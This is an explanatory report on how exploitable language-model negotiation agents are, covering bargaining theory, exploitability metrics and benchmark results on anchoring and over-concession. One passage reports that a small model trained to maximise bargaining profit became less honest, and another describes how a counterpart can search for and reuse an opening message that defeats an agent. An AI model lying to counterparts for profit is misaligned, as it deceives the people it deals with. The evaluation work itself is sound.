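# Strategic exploitability in frontier AI models: testing capable agents for weakness in bargaining

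## What it means for a capable model to be exploitable

Strategic exploitability is the degree to which an agent's counterpart, the human or AI it negotiates with, can profit from the agent's predictable habits. This matters in practice because companies have begun to use language models for procurement, contracting and sales, where a bad habit costs money for the agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for.

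The best models are now very capable in other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise may not come from greater ability alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes more broadly that frontier models have passed the documented performance of human experts on bounded, well-specified tasks.

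In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each side had its own private weights on the terms. In one set of 100 negotiations, the seller also received a ranked list of what the buyer cared about most. The seller did worse with the list than without it, and the buyer did better, though a human salesperson would expect to profit from such a list. In its reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working towards its answer), the seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly and early, but it then tended to concede those terms without getting enough in return. Final deals also followed the first price offered much more closely than they followed what either side valued.

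The team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. That model and the one tested first both date from 2025 and are well behind those on sale at the end of 2026. OpenAI's figures come from a different system. The contrast makes it worth testing whether the same model writes research code well and sells cars badly, but with different models involved, it does not prove this.

### The vocabulary of one sale

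Suppose a seller can supply an item at a cost of 40 and a buyer values it at 60. Each party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept rather than walk away, which is 40 for the seller and 60 for the buyer. The prices in between form the bargaining range, which papers often call the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Any deal in this range creates a total gain, or surplus, of 20. A price of 50 splits the surplus evenly, while a price of 57 gives 17 to the seller and 3 to the buyer.

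A party's outside option, or BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), is what it gets if the talks fail. So far both outside options are worth nothing. If a second buyer offers 48, the seller's position improves without any change in anyone's skill. The seller's reservation price rises to 48, the range narrows to 48–60, and the surplus from dealing with the first buyer drops to 12.

Usually neither side knows the other's reservation price, which leaves room for tactics. Suppose the buyer opens at 30. A buyer who could pay only 45 may be more likely to open there than one who could pay 60, so a sensible seller might lower its estimate of the buyer's limit a little. The offer is an anchor if it pulls the price down further than this information justifies. A threat is a conditional statement that harm will follow unless the other side meets a demand, as when the buyer says it will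 post a damaging review unless the price comes down to 42. An ultimatum is an offer that the buyer presents as final, such as 42 or no deal. If the offer really is final, a seller with a reservation price of 40, no other customer and no future business at stake should accept, because it earns 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Many offers presented as final are still negotiable.

A commitment makes an offer final in fact, because the party visibly removes its own freedom to back down. In the classic account, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so will convince no one. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 now leaves him over $1,000 worse off than walking away. His statement has become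 true, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. In the smaller sale, a buyer who would forfeit 20 for paying more than 44 lowers his reservation price from 60 to 44. The range shrinks to 40–44, so by limiting his own choices he can keep at least 16 of the surplus of 20.

This works because the commitment leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to save the deal. But it works only if the seller sees and understands the commitment, and if the commitment is hard to undo. In the house example, the seller might undo it by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. And if the buyer commits to 44 at the same moment the seller commits to 56, there is no sale and the whole surplus of 20 is lost.

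Carrying out a threat normally hurts the threatener too, so the target has reason to doubt it. The threat works only if the threatener has bound itself to follow through or the target is credulous, meaning ready to act on a claim without checking it.

Schelling observed that an agent with fixed instructions can be a strong negotiator. A buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months can credibly refuse to pay more. An AI agent with a hard spending cap is in the same position if the counterpart can verify the cap. In a footnote, Schelling also discussed agents whose rewards depend more on reaching agreement than on the terms. If training or instructions push an AI agent towards closing the deal, it has as much reason to accept a price of 42 as a price of 50.

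He was also sceptical that intelligence helps in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as someone who really is, and a threat cannot deter someone who is unable to understand it. Theory therefore gives no reason to assume that bargaining strength increases with general ability.

### Poor bargaining, random error and habit

An agent can get a bad result without being exploitable. For example, a seller agent might post a price of 50 and never change it, while a first-rate human negotiator might average 54 with the same buyers. The agent would earn 4 less per sale on average, but nothing a buyer said or did could lower its price.

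Imagine next an agent whose prices scatter between 42 and 58, with no relation to how the buyer behaves. It too averages 50. Its principal will dislike the uncertainty, but a buyer who negotiates once cannot steer the result. (A buyer who can restart the conversation as often as he likes is another matter. If every price in that span is equally likely, the lowest of ten attempts will average about 43.5. What such a buyer exploits is the agent's willingness to start afresh with anyone who asks.)

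An agent is exploitable if it has a regular habit that a counterpart can learn and profit from. One example is a seller that always meets the buyer halfway. Suppose it opens at 54 for an item that costs it 40. A buyer who opens at 46 pays 50, which looks fair and leaves the agent a profit of 10. A buyer who has noticed the rule opens at 30 and pays 42, and the agent's profit falls to 2. The difference of 8 between the two profits is the agent's exploitability gap, which researchers define formally in more than one way.

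An agent can bargain inefficiently without being exploited. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested agents in supply-chain bargaining with private information. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before accounting for delay. After accounting for delay, their share fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for a benchmark of rational players. The agents took about three rounds on average, while the benchmark took 1.25. The surplus lost to delay would have been shared by the two firms, and neither receives it. The paper separately examines how reliably agents avoid contracts that leave them worse off than no deal. Accepting such a contract is an exploitable weakness if a counterpart can bring it about on purpose, and a random error otherwise.

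Regularity in how models bargain is better documented. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four leading models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios that gave one side more power. The humans adjusted to the situation, while the models anchored at the extremes of the bargaining range and aimed for fixed points regardless of their leverage. This is plainly a habit, but it doesn't necessarily hurt the model's results. A seller that always opens near 60 is predictable and may do rather well as a result. Researchers still have to show that a counterpart can profit from the habit.

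*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* comes closer to doing so. It measured agents against rational and adversarial opponents and against the equilibrium of each game, a set of strategies in which no player could earn more by changing only its own. The agents conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchors and pressure. The games were auctions, markets and public goods problems, chosen because their equilibria can be calculated exactly, so the result carries over to open-ended haggling only by analogy. In the car sale, Cosentino and colleagues put copies of the same model on both sides. It looks like a counterpart could exploit the influence of the first price, but neither copy was looking for weaknesses, so the experiment did not test this.

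### The jagged capability profile

Experience with language models suggests that a model can be good at hard tasks and still have a habit as crude as splitting the difference. The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first circulated in 2023, introduced the phrase in its title. The researchers assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On one further task, chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were right less often than those without it, by 19 percentage points according to MIT Sloan's summary. Tasks within and beyond GPT-4's abilities seemed about equally difficult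 to the people doing them.

The term "jagged frontier" originally described people working with AI. Writers now call models themselves jagged, meaning that they are very capable at some tasks but weak at others that look no harder to people. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with spreading this usage. One of her examples of the confusion it causes is an Anthropic shop-keeping agent that sold metal objects at a loss without first looking up their cost.

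The definition depends on comparing models with people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a model on each task by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the human average, and using the spread of those scores as a jaggedness index. A model that beats people by the same margin on every task has an index of zero. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average on the same tasks, and the index fell to 0.91. The two tasks were chosen to illustrate the method and prove little about either model's whole profile, but the example suggests that a particular weakness may not be permanent.

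OpenAI's November figures show a more recent gap in performance between tasks. Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, its agents succeeded without help an estimated 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports these rates. Both jobs are ordinary work at one AI company, and neither involves an opponent. By the standard of Morris and colleagues, the gap is jagged only to the extent that people would not find serving code correspondingly harder, which the two percentages don't measure.

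### Why an average score is not enough

Uneven ability does much more harm when a model faces an opponent, but averages can mislead even without one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are the points where a model knows the answer. The planks between them are where it has to interpolate, and they sag more over longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres. In the paper's full model, the expected squared error at any point is the product of its distances from the two nearest pylons, divided by the length of the span. This is 0.5 in the middle of a short span and 2 in the middle of a long one.

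Gans's walker isn't looking for weak points in the bridge and meets each span in proportion to its length. A counterpart in a negotiation can go straight to a weak point, like the middle of an 8-metre span, and stay there, so neither the average span of 5 metres nor the length-weighted average of 6.8 metres is the relevant number.

The same arithmetic applies to the sale at 40 and 60. Suppose a seller agent earns 10 after 99 of the 100 opening messages a buyer might send, and 0 after the other one. A tester who samples the messages at random will accurately report an average profit of 9.9. If no deal can earn more than 10, that average also implies that total failures make up at most 1% of the tester's mix. But in real sales the buyer chooses which messages to send. A buyer who tries them in random order will find the bad one after about fifty attempts on average, and can then open with it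 every time, reducing the agent's profit to 0. If other principals run the same model, the message may well work on their agents too.

Searching for a model's weaknesses takes time and effort, which limits the danger. Someone who wants a single item will not sit through fifty negotiations to save 10, but a firm that buys thousands might. Greater capability also helps. In Gans's example, doubling the density of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which halves the longest span. The walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and a counterpart can still easily find the weak areas.

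## Choosing a yardstick for good bargaining

Suppose a seller agent whose item costs 40 sells it for 52 to a buyer who would have paid 60. Researchers can reach opposite verdicts on this agent, depending on what they compare the result with. The agent took 12 of the surplus of 20, more than half, but a tougher seller might have taken 17, and a buyer who had studied the agent beforehand might have paid only 43.

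### Share of the surplus

The simplest score is the share of the surplus that the agent captures, here 12/20 or 0.6. It puts a sale of rice and a sale of a house on the same scale. To compute it, the tester has to know both reservation prices, which is easy in a simulation but usually impossible in a real sale.

A failed negotiation counts as zero, so the average share depends on how often the agent closes a feasible deal and how much it gets when it does. The deal rate alone can be misleading. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model as a buyer and tested it against a seller with a desperate, begging persona. The trained buyer closed 77% of deals and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 closed 89%, but the trained buyer's average reward was 0.695, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4.

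The share also depends on who is on the other side. In self-play, where copies of one model take both sides, the two shares of every deal add up to one, so the result can't show how strong the model is overall. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers took an average of 70% of the surplus when Alibaba's Qwen models played themselves, 50% with Google's models and 40% with OpenAI's. Qwen's result could come from good buying or bad selling. Matches between providers pointed to bad selling, since the strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller, while its Google rival kept 48%.

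### Nash's even split

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what deal two rational people should expect to reach. His conditions were that no other deal is better for both, that people in identical positions get identical gains, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the deal. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains meets these conditions. In the sale, the product is (p − 40)(60 − p), where p is the price. It is 51 at a price of 57, 96 at 52, and peaks at 100 when the price is 50. When gains are in money, the rule gives both parties the same profit. If the seller has a second buyer offering 48, the seller's gain is measured from 48 instead of 40, and the solution moves to 54.

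Nash's solution is easy to calculate and takes account of outside options, but it assumes that the two parties are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. A test of bargaining skill is meant to measure differences in skill. The price of 50 is therefore a reference point, and if a seller gets 57, the difference of 7 should not be counted as an error.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, use the Nash solution in this descriptive way. They had copies of a model haggle over cheap groceries and household goods. In each round both sides named a price at the same time, and once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, they traded at the midpoint. When both sides knew both reservation prices, all five models tested settled close to the Nash price.

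In another condition, the seller knew both reservation prices and the buyer knew only the range in which the seller's lay. With Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides, the price fell below the Nash price by 21% of the surplus. In the sale with reservation prices of 40 and 60, that would mean a price of about 46 instead of 50. Equilibrium models of similar games predict that the informed side will take most of the surplus, so by that standard the seller fell short by much more than 4.

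### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Nash's solution leaves out the haggling. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models it as two players taking turns to make offers, with delay reducing the value of a deal. A discount factor expresses this loss. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

Suppose the seller moves first and claims a share x. If the buyer refuses, it makes the next offer and claims a share y. The seller has to leave the buyer what waiting is worth, which is d2·y, so x = 1 − d2·y. The same reasoning applied to the buyer's offer gives y = 1 − d1·x. Solving the two equations gives

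first mover's share = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

where d1 and d2 are the discount factors of the first and second mover. If both are 0.9, the share is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. The seller gets 10.5 of the 20, for a price near 50.5. If the buyer is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, the seller's share rises to 0.714 and the price to about 54.3. In either case the buyer accepts the first offer.

Rubinstein's price is therefore close to Nash's when the players are patient and evenly matched. His model also explains uneven splits and gives a standard for how quickly players should agree, but its results depend heavily on how delay harms them. Rubinstein also considered players who each bear a fixed cost per round. In that case, the first mover takes the whole surplus if its cost is lower, but gets only an amount equal to the other player's cost per round if its cost is higher, so a tiny change in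 costs can switch the outcome from one extreme to the other.

Software has no obvious discount factor. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) estimated one from the prices that copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, agreed on. When the seller's cost changed, its share stayed roughly constant, as the formula requires, and prompts describing a busy agent in a hurry lowered the estimated factor. These results support the general form of the theory, but a factor fitted to the prices can't show whether the prices were good.

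*When LLM Agents Negotiate* stated the discount factors in the prompt. These factors explained 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in the surplus split. Anyone comparing two models on their share of the surplus should therefore check that both had the same instructions about patience.

### Deals worse than walking away

A tester who knows only the agent's own reservation price can still count the deals that leave the principal worse off than no deal, such as a sale at 39 in the example. The tester doesn't need to decide how the gains should be split. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, one side or the other accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest group of models. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

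The count is a useful minimum standard, but it no longer separates the best models. An agent can also get a perfect score by refusing every offer.

### The exploitability gap

The scores so far describe how an agent did against one counterpart. To measure exploitability, a tester has to change the counterpart and see how much the agent loses. If u(agent, X) is the agent's average profit against a counterpart X, then

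exploitability gap = u(agent, benchmark) − u(agent, best responder)

The benchmark is a reference counterpart that the tester chooses. The best responder is the counterpart that earns the most against this agent. Suppose the agent sells an item that costs it 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer, so the surplus is 20. If the agent sells at 52 to the benchmark buyer and at 43 to the best responder, which knows its habits, its profits are 12 and 3. The gap is 9 out of a surplus of 20.

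A tester should report both profits along with the gap, since an agent that sells to everyone at 41 has a gap of zero despite its low price. The gap also depends on the benchmark. A tougher one that already gets the price down to 46 would shrink the gap from 9 to 3 without any change in the agent.

The best responder must maximise its own profit. A buyer that aims only to hurt the seller can refuse every offer and leave any seller with zero profit. The "gap" would then be 12 for the agent that sells to the benchmark at 52 and 1 for the agent that sells at 41, so the better bargainer would look more exploitable. A buyer that refuses every offer also gives up its own gain from the deal, which few real buyers would do. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), a test of negotiation among several language models, separates the two motives by using greedy players that still aim for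 a deal and adversarial ones that try to sabotage it.

This distinction disappears in two-player zero-sum games such as heads-up poker. One player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent that maximises its own reward also minimises the agent's, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out. For these games, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the usual definition of a strategy's exploitability as the payoff of a best-responding opponent minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Equivalently, it is the agent's equilibrium payoff minus its payoff against the best responder.

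The bargaining gap has the same form, but it uses a chosen benchmark instead of the equilibrium because bargaining can have many equilibria. If the buyer and seller each name one final price, every price from 40 to 60 is an equilibrium, because each side does best to accept whatever price in that range the other insists on. For example, a buyer facing a seller who insists on 57 does best to pay 57.

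A best responder in bargaining can even leave the agent better off than the benchmark does. Suppose the agent is selling to a benchmark buyer that pays 52 but walks out of half its negotiations, so the agent earns 6 on average. A best responder that always buys at 48 earns more than the benchmark buyer and leaves the agent with 8, so the gap is −2 and no one has exploited the agent.

In large games, researchers can rarely calculate the best response exactly. They can train an opponent to approximate it, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) did. But *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes that this gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might find better exploits.

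### A simulated counterpart with a known type

In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models bargain over a price with a program. Before each negotiation, the program draws a hidden type, which consists of a reservation price (the worst price it will accept), a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It is more likely to accept an offer when the offer is generous, its urgency is high or the deadline is close. If it doesn't accept, it usually makes a counteroffer between its last price and its reservation price. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but can't change its decisions.

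The evaluators know the type and the rules, so they can compute a near-optimal strategy, which they call the oracle, against the program. All agents face the same set of draws, so differences in their results come from the agents.

The negotiations cover three situations: a deal is possible, a deal is possible and the program is under extra time pressure, or no price suits both sides. The program has six versions. Four vary in how strongly the program reacts to the agent's recent moves and in whether its wording reveals its stance. Another adds noise, and the last bargains hard. Each agent plays 100 negotiations for each of the 18 combinations, or 1,800 in total, half as buyer and half as seller.

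The team tested 13 models, with three simple rules for comparison. Each rule gives up a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to its own reservation price with every offer. A selection of the results:

| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Average share of surplus | Percentage of oracle's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 66.6% |
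| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 22.2% |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 42.7% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, all twelve models closed at least 95% of the feasible deals. Of those twelve, Doubao closed the most deals and earned the least. It took 0.523 of the surplus in the deals it closed, which in the sale at 40 and 60 would mean selling at about 50.5. That is almost exactly the price Nash and Rubinstein would recommend, but Doubao's share was only 57% of what the oracle achieved. Because the program keeps conceding towards its limit, a good bargainer should get well past an even split, so a theory of two equally rational players sets too low a standard here.

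Because the evaluators know the hidden type, they can also reveal it to the agent. Zhang and colleagues reran negotiations, giving the agent the correct probabilities of each type in some and the type itself in others. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18% of the gap to the oracle, and the type closed another 53%. The remaining 29% came from failing to make the best use of full information. For GPT-4o-mini, that failure accounted for 98% of the gap.

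Extra information could even hurt. All 13 models earned less, by 0.009 to 0.063 of the surplus, when the program's wording gave real clues to its stance than when it didn't. This resembles the car sale in which a seller did worse when given a list of the buyer's priorities.

The ranking of models barely changed when the team replaced the invented prices with data on 831 Amazon products. GPT-4o-mini did worse in a commercial version of the test, which adds resale values, delivery costs and overheads. In the main test it never agreed to a deal when none was feasible, but in the commercial version Zhang and colleagues report that 32.6% of the deals it closed lost money. An agent that makes few bad deals when it is given its reservation price may make more in work where it has to calculate that price.

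TERMS-Bench measures an agent's distance to the oracle, which is how much more the agent could have earned against a given counterpart. It doesn't measure the exploitability gap, which is how much less the agent would earn if the counterpart were fitted to its habits. Even the hardball program uses settings that the team fixed in advance for all agents.

### Games with calculable equilibria

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, comes closer to testing exploitability directly because it uses adversarial opponents and games whose equilibrium the researchers can calculate.

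In a textbook auction, we can calculate exactly how much a bad bid loses. Two bidders each have a private value that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. Against such an opponent, a bidder with a value of 60 earns 18 on average by bidding 30 and 10 by bidding 50, so the overbid costs it 8 on average.

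Besides conceding too much, the language models often produced inefficient outcomes, even in simple games. But equilibrium play isn't always efficient either. In a standard public goods game, four players have 10 tokens each and can put any number into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half a token for each one they put in, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone ends with 10. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20.

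An agent that contributes in this game departs from equilibrium and can be exploited by free riders, but a group of such agents does twice as well as a group of equilibrium players. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) points out that agents may also learn to cooperate during training in games where both sides can gain, and that an opponent may then exploit that cooperation. Evaluators therefore have to consider an agent's distance from equilibrium together with its losses to an opponent that exploits it.

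### Scripts, models and people as counterparts

A scripted counterpart behaves the same way for every agent, which makes comparisons fair and failures easier to trace. But it tests only the tactics its designers thought of. Even a crude script can reveal weaknesses, though. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues tested nine language-model variants and some simpler bargainers on dividing a set of items. They treated each bargainer as a possible strategy, estimated the payoffs and looked for equilibria. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in Gemini and Claude models, while OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable. These models are now old, and the ranking depends on which bargainers were in the pool.

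A language model used as the counterpart can improvise and argue in ordinary language, but the result then depends on the habits of both models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that swapping the buyer and seller roles between two providers' models changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

Human counterparts matter most for an agent that will face human customers, but testing with them is slow and expensive, and human performance is not the upper limit. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. People and language models achieved similar total surplus, but the models traded more conservatively, a difference that comparing surplus alone would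 miss.

People also depart from the theory. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that learning and fairness mattered as well as rationality. It could explain the size of the deviations only by allowing for a tendency, well known from ultimatum experiments, to refuse unequal offers.

### Mistake, preference or unclear instruction

If people care about fairness, a concession by an AI agent may not be a mistake. A seller that takes 50 when it could have had 54 may be following a reasonable default of treating customers well, and a principal who wants repeat business might approve. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) therefore scores buyers with a measure that reflects human preferences about the process as well as the outcome. A score based only on money also rewards profitable lies. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model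 to maximise profit, it became better at bargaining but less honest.

Unclear instructions can also make an agent look weak. In early trials, Deng and colleagues saw agents compromise on their minimum acceptable price, sometimes treating it as a target. Prompts that repeatedly described the minimum as absolute almost eliminated this behaviour. TERMS-Bench results are open to some of the same doubt, because the benchmark assigns the agent a reservation price but doesn't prescribe the rest of its behaviour. Doubao's nearly even splits could reflect weak bargaining, or a default tendency towards fairness that no instruction overrode.

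Stating the principal's aim in the prompt helps to separate these explanations. Deng and colleagues told the seller to get the highest possible price, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gave its agents the payoff formulas. With the aim stated, it is hard to defend a loss-making contract as a preference.

The most informative test uses both kinds of prompt. Suppose a seller with a bare prompt gets 46. The tester then adds that the principal wants the highest price above 40, doesn't care about the buyer's profit and values a failed sale at zero. If the price rises to 54, the bare prompt caused the low price. If it stays at 46, the model either can't do better or doesn't follow the instruction, and more wording of this kind is unlikely to help the principal.

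The exploitability gap is another check. A seller that wants an even split and knows the buyer's limit of 60 will charge 50 whether or not the buyer has studied it, so its gap is zero. But real sellers rarely know the buyer's limit. If the buyer convinces the same seller that it can pay no more than 46, the seller will settle at 43. The seller's preference for fairness may be legitimate, but the buyer has still used it to gain an extra 7.

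## Testing whether the opening offer decides the outcome

The opening offer is the easiest thing for a counterpart to change. If an agent sells an item for less when the buyer opens at 20 instead of 40, any buyer can take advantage of this without studying the agent.

People have a weakness of this kind. In a study published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Psychologists measure this effect with an anchoring index, which is the change in the answers divided by the change in the anchor (here, the number on the wheel). The index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their answers move one for one with it. In this study it was 20/55, or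 about 0.36.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that language models also often shift their estimates towards an anchor, by amounts that vary between models. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) measured an index of zero for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on questions of known fact. On questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, about twice the 0.49 that Bose takes as the human baseline. Bose points out that rational behaviour could explain this as well as bias could. Someone guessing the price of a made-up commodity has no information except the one number they have heard.

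In bargaining too, the opening offer is usually evidence of value, so a tester has to find out whether final prices follow it even when it is unrelated to value.

### The correlation between first offer and final price

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models sell an item, divide a sum of money or swap resources. To look for anchoring, they had two copies of GPT-4 play 100 sales. In each game the platform drew the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80, and the seller opened. The rank correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.716. (A rank correlation is 1 if sorting the games by first offer and by final price gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders have nothing to do with each other.)

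Both copies also tended to propose a price about halfway between the last two offers. The researchers then gave some buyers a valuation roughly ten times the seller's cost. These buyers offered more than the seller's first price 41% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers, and telling them to be self-interested made no significant difference. In these games, the buyer's own valuation seems to have raised its offers more than the seller's first price lowered them.

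*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models in the same three games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o. The first comparison used sales in which the item cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games as seller and 120 as buyer, with 20 games in each role against each of the six models, including itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller and a weak buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. In the game of dividing 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83 on average when it made the first proposal to GPT-4.1 mini.

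The anchoring test repeated the 2024 experiment, with its random costs and values, using 100 self-play games. The correlation between the opening offer and the outcome was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stayed high when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was changed. Between the lowest and highest temperatures tested, the correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.90 for Claude and from 0.90 to 0.92 for Gemini.

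Ríos and colleagues also looked at how sellers chose their opening prices. Costs were spread between 20 and 40, but the openings bunched at a few round numbers, especially 50 and other multiples of 5. The researchers call this "semantic anchoring", meaning that the model picks a familiar number instead of working out a price from its cost. This habit can lose the seller money. A seller with a cost of 40 who opens at 50 to a buyer who would pay 80 has given away three quarters of the surplus before the buyer responds. But if sellers with very different costs all open at 50, the buyer learns little about any one seller's cost.

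### Models that return to the same price

Shah and colleagues studied the whole sequence of offers. They fitted each negotiator's offers with a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends:

offer in round x = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the centre of the negotiator's offers, b is half the total distance they move, a is the pace of that movement and c is its timing. For a seller who comes down from 58 to 50, d is 54 and b has a magnitude of 4. Most of the movement happens within a window of about 1.32/|a| rounds. The team's rigidity index is the share of the negotiation that falls outside this window. In a six-round negotiation, a pace of 1 gives an index of 0.78 (one short burst of concessions), and a pace of 0.25 gives 0.12 (steady concessions throughout).

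The negotiators haggled over a house with an asking price of $240,000, which both sides knew. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated against itself 100 times. The results for people came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

| Negotiators | Median price | Centre of buyer's offers | Buyer's rigidity |
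|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | 0.39 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 0.008 |

People settled in the middle of the bargaining range, while two of the models settled at its lower end. When the researchers varied each side's outside option and time pressure, the prices often stayed at one end of the range or moved to the wrong end. With a strong buyer, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. With a strong seller, GPT-4o-mini's median was $225,000, the least the seller could accept.

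Shah and colleagues call d the "anchor", but it describes a negotiator's own offers, not the influence of the other side's offer. If the $240,000 asking price had strongly influenced these models, they would have settled near the top of the range. The low prices also have simpler explanations. Several of the models revealed their minimum early when selling, and a buyer who knows the seller's minimum has good reason to offer exactly that. In the scenarios with unequal power, the buyer's prompt gave $225,000 as its target, so a buyer that opened there may just have been following instructions.

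### Why a correlation does not prove bias

Opening offers and final prices can be strongly correlated even when the negotiators have no bias. Suppose the buyer's value is always 70 and the seller's cost is 20, 30 or 40. The seller opens 30 above cost, at 50, 60 or 70. It then proves its cost with an invoice, and the two sides split the surplus evenly by agreeing on a price of 45, 50 or 55. The opening and the price are perfectly correlated because both depend on the seller's cost, but the opening has no influence on the price.

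Without the invoice, even a rational buyer would pay more after a higher opening offer, because the offer is a clue to the seller's cost. Opening offers also depend on what the opener knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that 71% of sellers who didn't know the buyer's limit opened above it, and 66% of buyers who didn't know the seller's limit opened below it. When both sides knew both limits, only 5–7% of opening offers were beyond the other side's limit.

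In self-play, a high opening offer may also precede a high final price because the seller happens to be stubborn in that game. A stubborn seller may both open high and concede slowly, and the slow concessions will keep the final price high even if the buyer ignores the opening. This explanation is also possible for the car sale in which Cosentino and colleagues saw deals follow the first price.

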